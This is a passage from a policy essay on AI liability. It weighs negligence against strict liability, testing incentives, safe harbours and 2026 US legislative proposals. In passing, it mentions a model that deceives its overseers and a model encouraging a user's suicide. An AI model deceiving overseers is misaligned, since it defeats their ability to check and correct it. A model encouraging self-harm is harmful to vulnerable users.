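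Ramakrishnan also shares Shavell's view that negligence gives a company better incentives than strict liability when a catastrophe would bankrupt it. Suppose one way of releasing a model carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and a more profitable way carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. A developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either catastrophe, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might keep its money, because a jury could find that it took reasonable care. A company's general counsel can use the same argument to get more tests approved.

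In his second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three sets of safety measures against a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. He gives the costs and risks, from which one can calculate the company's expected total spending on safety measures and damages.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability | Total if courts require advanced measures | Total if courts require comprehensive measures |
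|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | **$60 million** | $60 million | **$60 million** |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | **$50 million** | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The cheapest choice in each situation is in bold. Under strict liability, the company takes only the basic measures. Negligence leads to more safety if courts treat the advanced measures as reasonable care, because the company then spends $40 million more on safety to avoid $50 million of expected damages. But a court that compared costs and benefits would require the comprehensive measures, since they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. The company would then take only the basic measures and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

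With these figures, negligence gives the company too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures, although Ramakrishnan says it gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger sets. His claim that the problem remains severe under negligence too is better supported. A developer with $100 billion would choose the comprehensive measures under either rule, so the choice between the rules matters most for companies whose assets are small compared with the harm they could do.

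### Proving that a test would have helped

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer carelessly failed to run a test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Weil considers this a strong reason to prefer strict liability, because nobody can trace the cause through the inner workings of a model.

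Courts have often made causation easier to prove when a whole class of victims would otherwise get nothing. Ramakrishnan's examples include missing warnings, where courts presume that the victim would have read and followed the warning, and asbestos, where the ordinary rules would have defeated many cancer patients' claims. One federal court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. That rule could apply if a developer failed to test a model for biological risks and someone then used the model in a biological attack.

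He would go further and let a plaintiff reach a jury just by showing that the model malfunctioned badly, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide. The plaintiff would not have to find an expert willing to testify against the company, which may be hard when many experts used to work for AI developers or depend on them for access.

Liability rules don't help if nobody knows which model the attacker used. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can keep records of what users asked. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model in private, and the developer has no record of what they asked. Causation is then harder to prove, so developers are less likely to be held liable if they choose this more dangerous way of releasing a model. Strict liability would not remove this advantage, because the plaintiff would still have to connect the model to the attack.

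### Test results as evidence

As in the *New York Times* case, test results can help or hurt a company in court. If the results show that the company knew about a danger to people, they may expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan compares this with litigation over toxic substances, where a manufacturer could rationally decide not to find out whether its product caused cancer.

The fear of creating evidence probably does more damage to testing for catastrophic risks than to copyright testing. If a developer avoids a memorisation test, any newspaper can still find the fault by prompting the model, but outsiders may have no way to test whether a model deceives its overseers. This is also why Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" and that regulation in advance is urgently needed. In 2024 he had argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly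 because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared.

He suggests several changes that would make ignorance more expensive for developers. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra if it had failed to look for the harm, disclose it, or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally. Personal liability would matter to managers even if their company was about to go bankrupt. Sellers reports that Anthropic's costs for insuring its directors and officers are already rising. Such insurance would weaken the deterrent effect of personal liability unless the law forbade it.

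The EU has taken a small step in the same direction with a revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. This makes it risky for a company to hide a test result, but that risk doesn't arise if the company never ran the test.

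Required tests deal with this problem better than any change in liability. When the law requires a weapons test, a company can't legally skip it to stay ignorant of the results. But companies could still choose an easy version of the test or tell employees to write as little as possible about the results.

### Safe harbours for companies that test

The law could protect companies that test their models instead of punishing those that don't. A safe harbour shields a company from some or all claims if it meets certain conditions. Colorado's defence for companies that find and fix violations through red teaming was narrow. California's SB 813 was broader. As introduced in 2025, it would have given developers a defence against personal injury claims if a private body had certified their models. In Congress, the RISE Act of 2025 offered developers protection from certain claims over professionals'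 use of their AI if they published model cards and design specifications. These conditions reward disclosure but do not require any particular test.

The value of a safe harbour to a developer depends on the claims it covers. In the invented example with a $1.5 billion copyright claim and a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer expected to pay only $20 million for the catastrophe. Protection from catastrophe claims would be worth at most $20 million, so the developer would not spend $30 million on tests to get it. Protection from the copyright claim would be worth up to $150 million. A legislature could encourage much more weapons testing by offering immunity from copyright suits, but authors would lose the compensation they might have won.

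The main objection is that companies would test for show. Once a developer has its certificate, further testing gives it no more legal protection, so it will tend to stop at the minimum. It will also look for a lenient certifier, a practice Anthropic (2026) calls "evaluator shopping" in its policy recommendations, the Advanced AI Framework. The framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random.

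If the test missed the danger, victims would also lose their claims. A less drastic option is to protect the test results but still let victims sue. American courts may not admit federal investigators' reports on plane crashes as evidence in suits for damages. This makes it easier for airlines to speak frankly, and passengers' families can still sue. A similar rule for AI tests would make companies less afraid of creating evidence against themselves. But it would also have kept some useful material from families like the Raines, whose case relies partly on how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

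*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours safe harbours for outside evaluators. These protect researchers from being sued or banned for testing a company's model without permission. They don't change the company's liability, so victims lose no claims against it.

### Congress and the companies in late 2026

Members of Congress have proposed both required tests and easier lawsuits. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected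 the draft within hours. Two audits a year would be more than Illinois requires, but the override would probably have suspended the state laws on catastrophic risk.

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists one that would require outside audits and incident reports. In the Senate, a small group led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that this bill would create a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published a text. A duty of care could make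 negligence claims easier if it let victims sue, but it would help those claims much less if only the government could enforce it.

Other proposals deal with lawsuits directly. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules similar to those for defective products. In October 2026, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks. California has already passed a law that prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

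AI companies have generally resisted new liability. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and would have let the attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic now asks for mandatory testing but not for more liability. Its June 2026 framework would require large developers to test for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), hire at least one independent evaluator and publish the results. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, which would avoid the weakness of New York's $1 million penalty. Anthropic also says compliance should not give developers immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. That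 position could cost the company money, since it would benefit from such protection.

Anthropic's lobbying has still drawn criticism. In October the press obtained a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the draft would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the threshold came from California law and did not absolve companies of liability. He also said the draft preserved the role of state courts in liability cases.

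In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the government should be able to withdraw a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He also objected that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The second objection seems right, and assigning evaluators randomly, as Anthropic's own framework suggests, would partly address it.

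*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Liability is not among them. If Congress adopted these principles and left state law unchanged, Anthropic would have to run more tests for catastrophic risks, but the most it could expect to pay for a catastrophe would still be the value of its assets.
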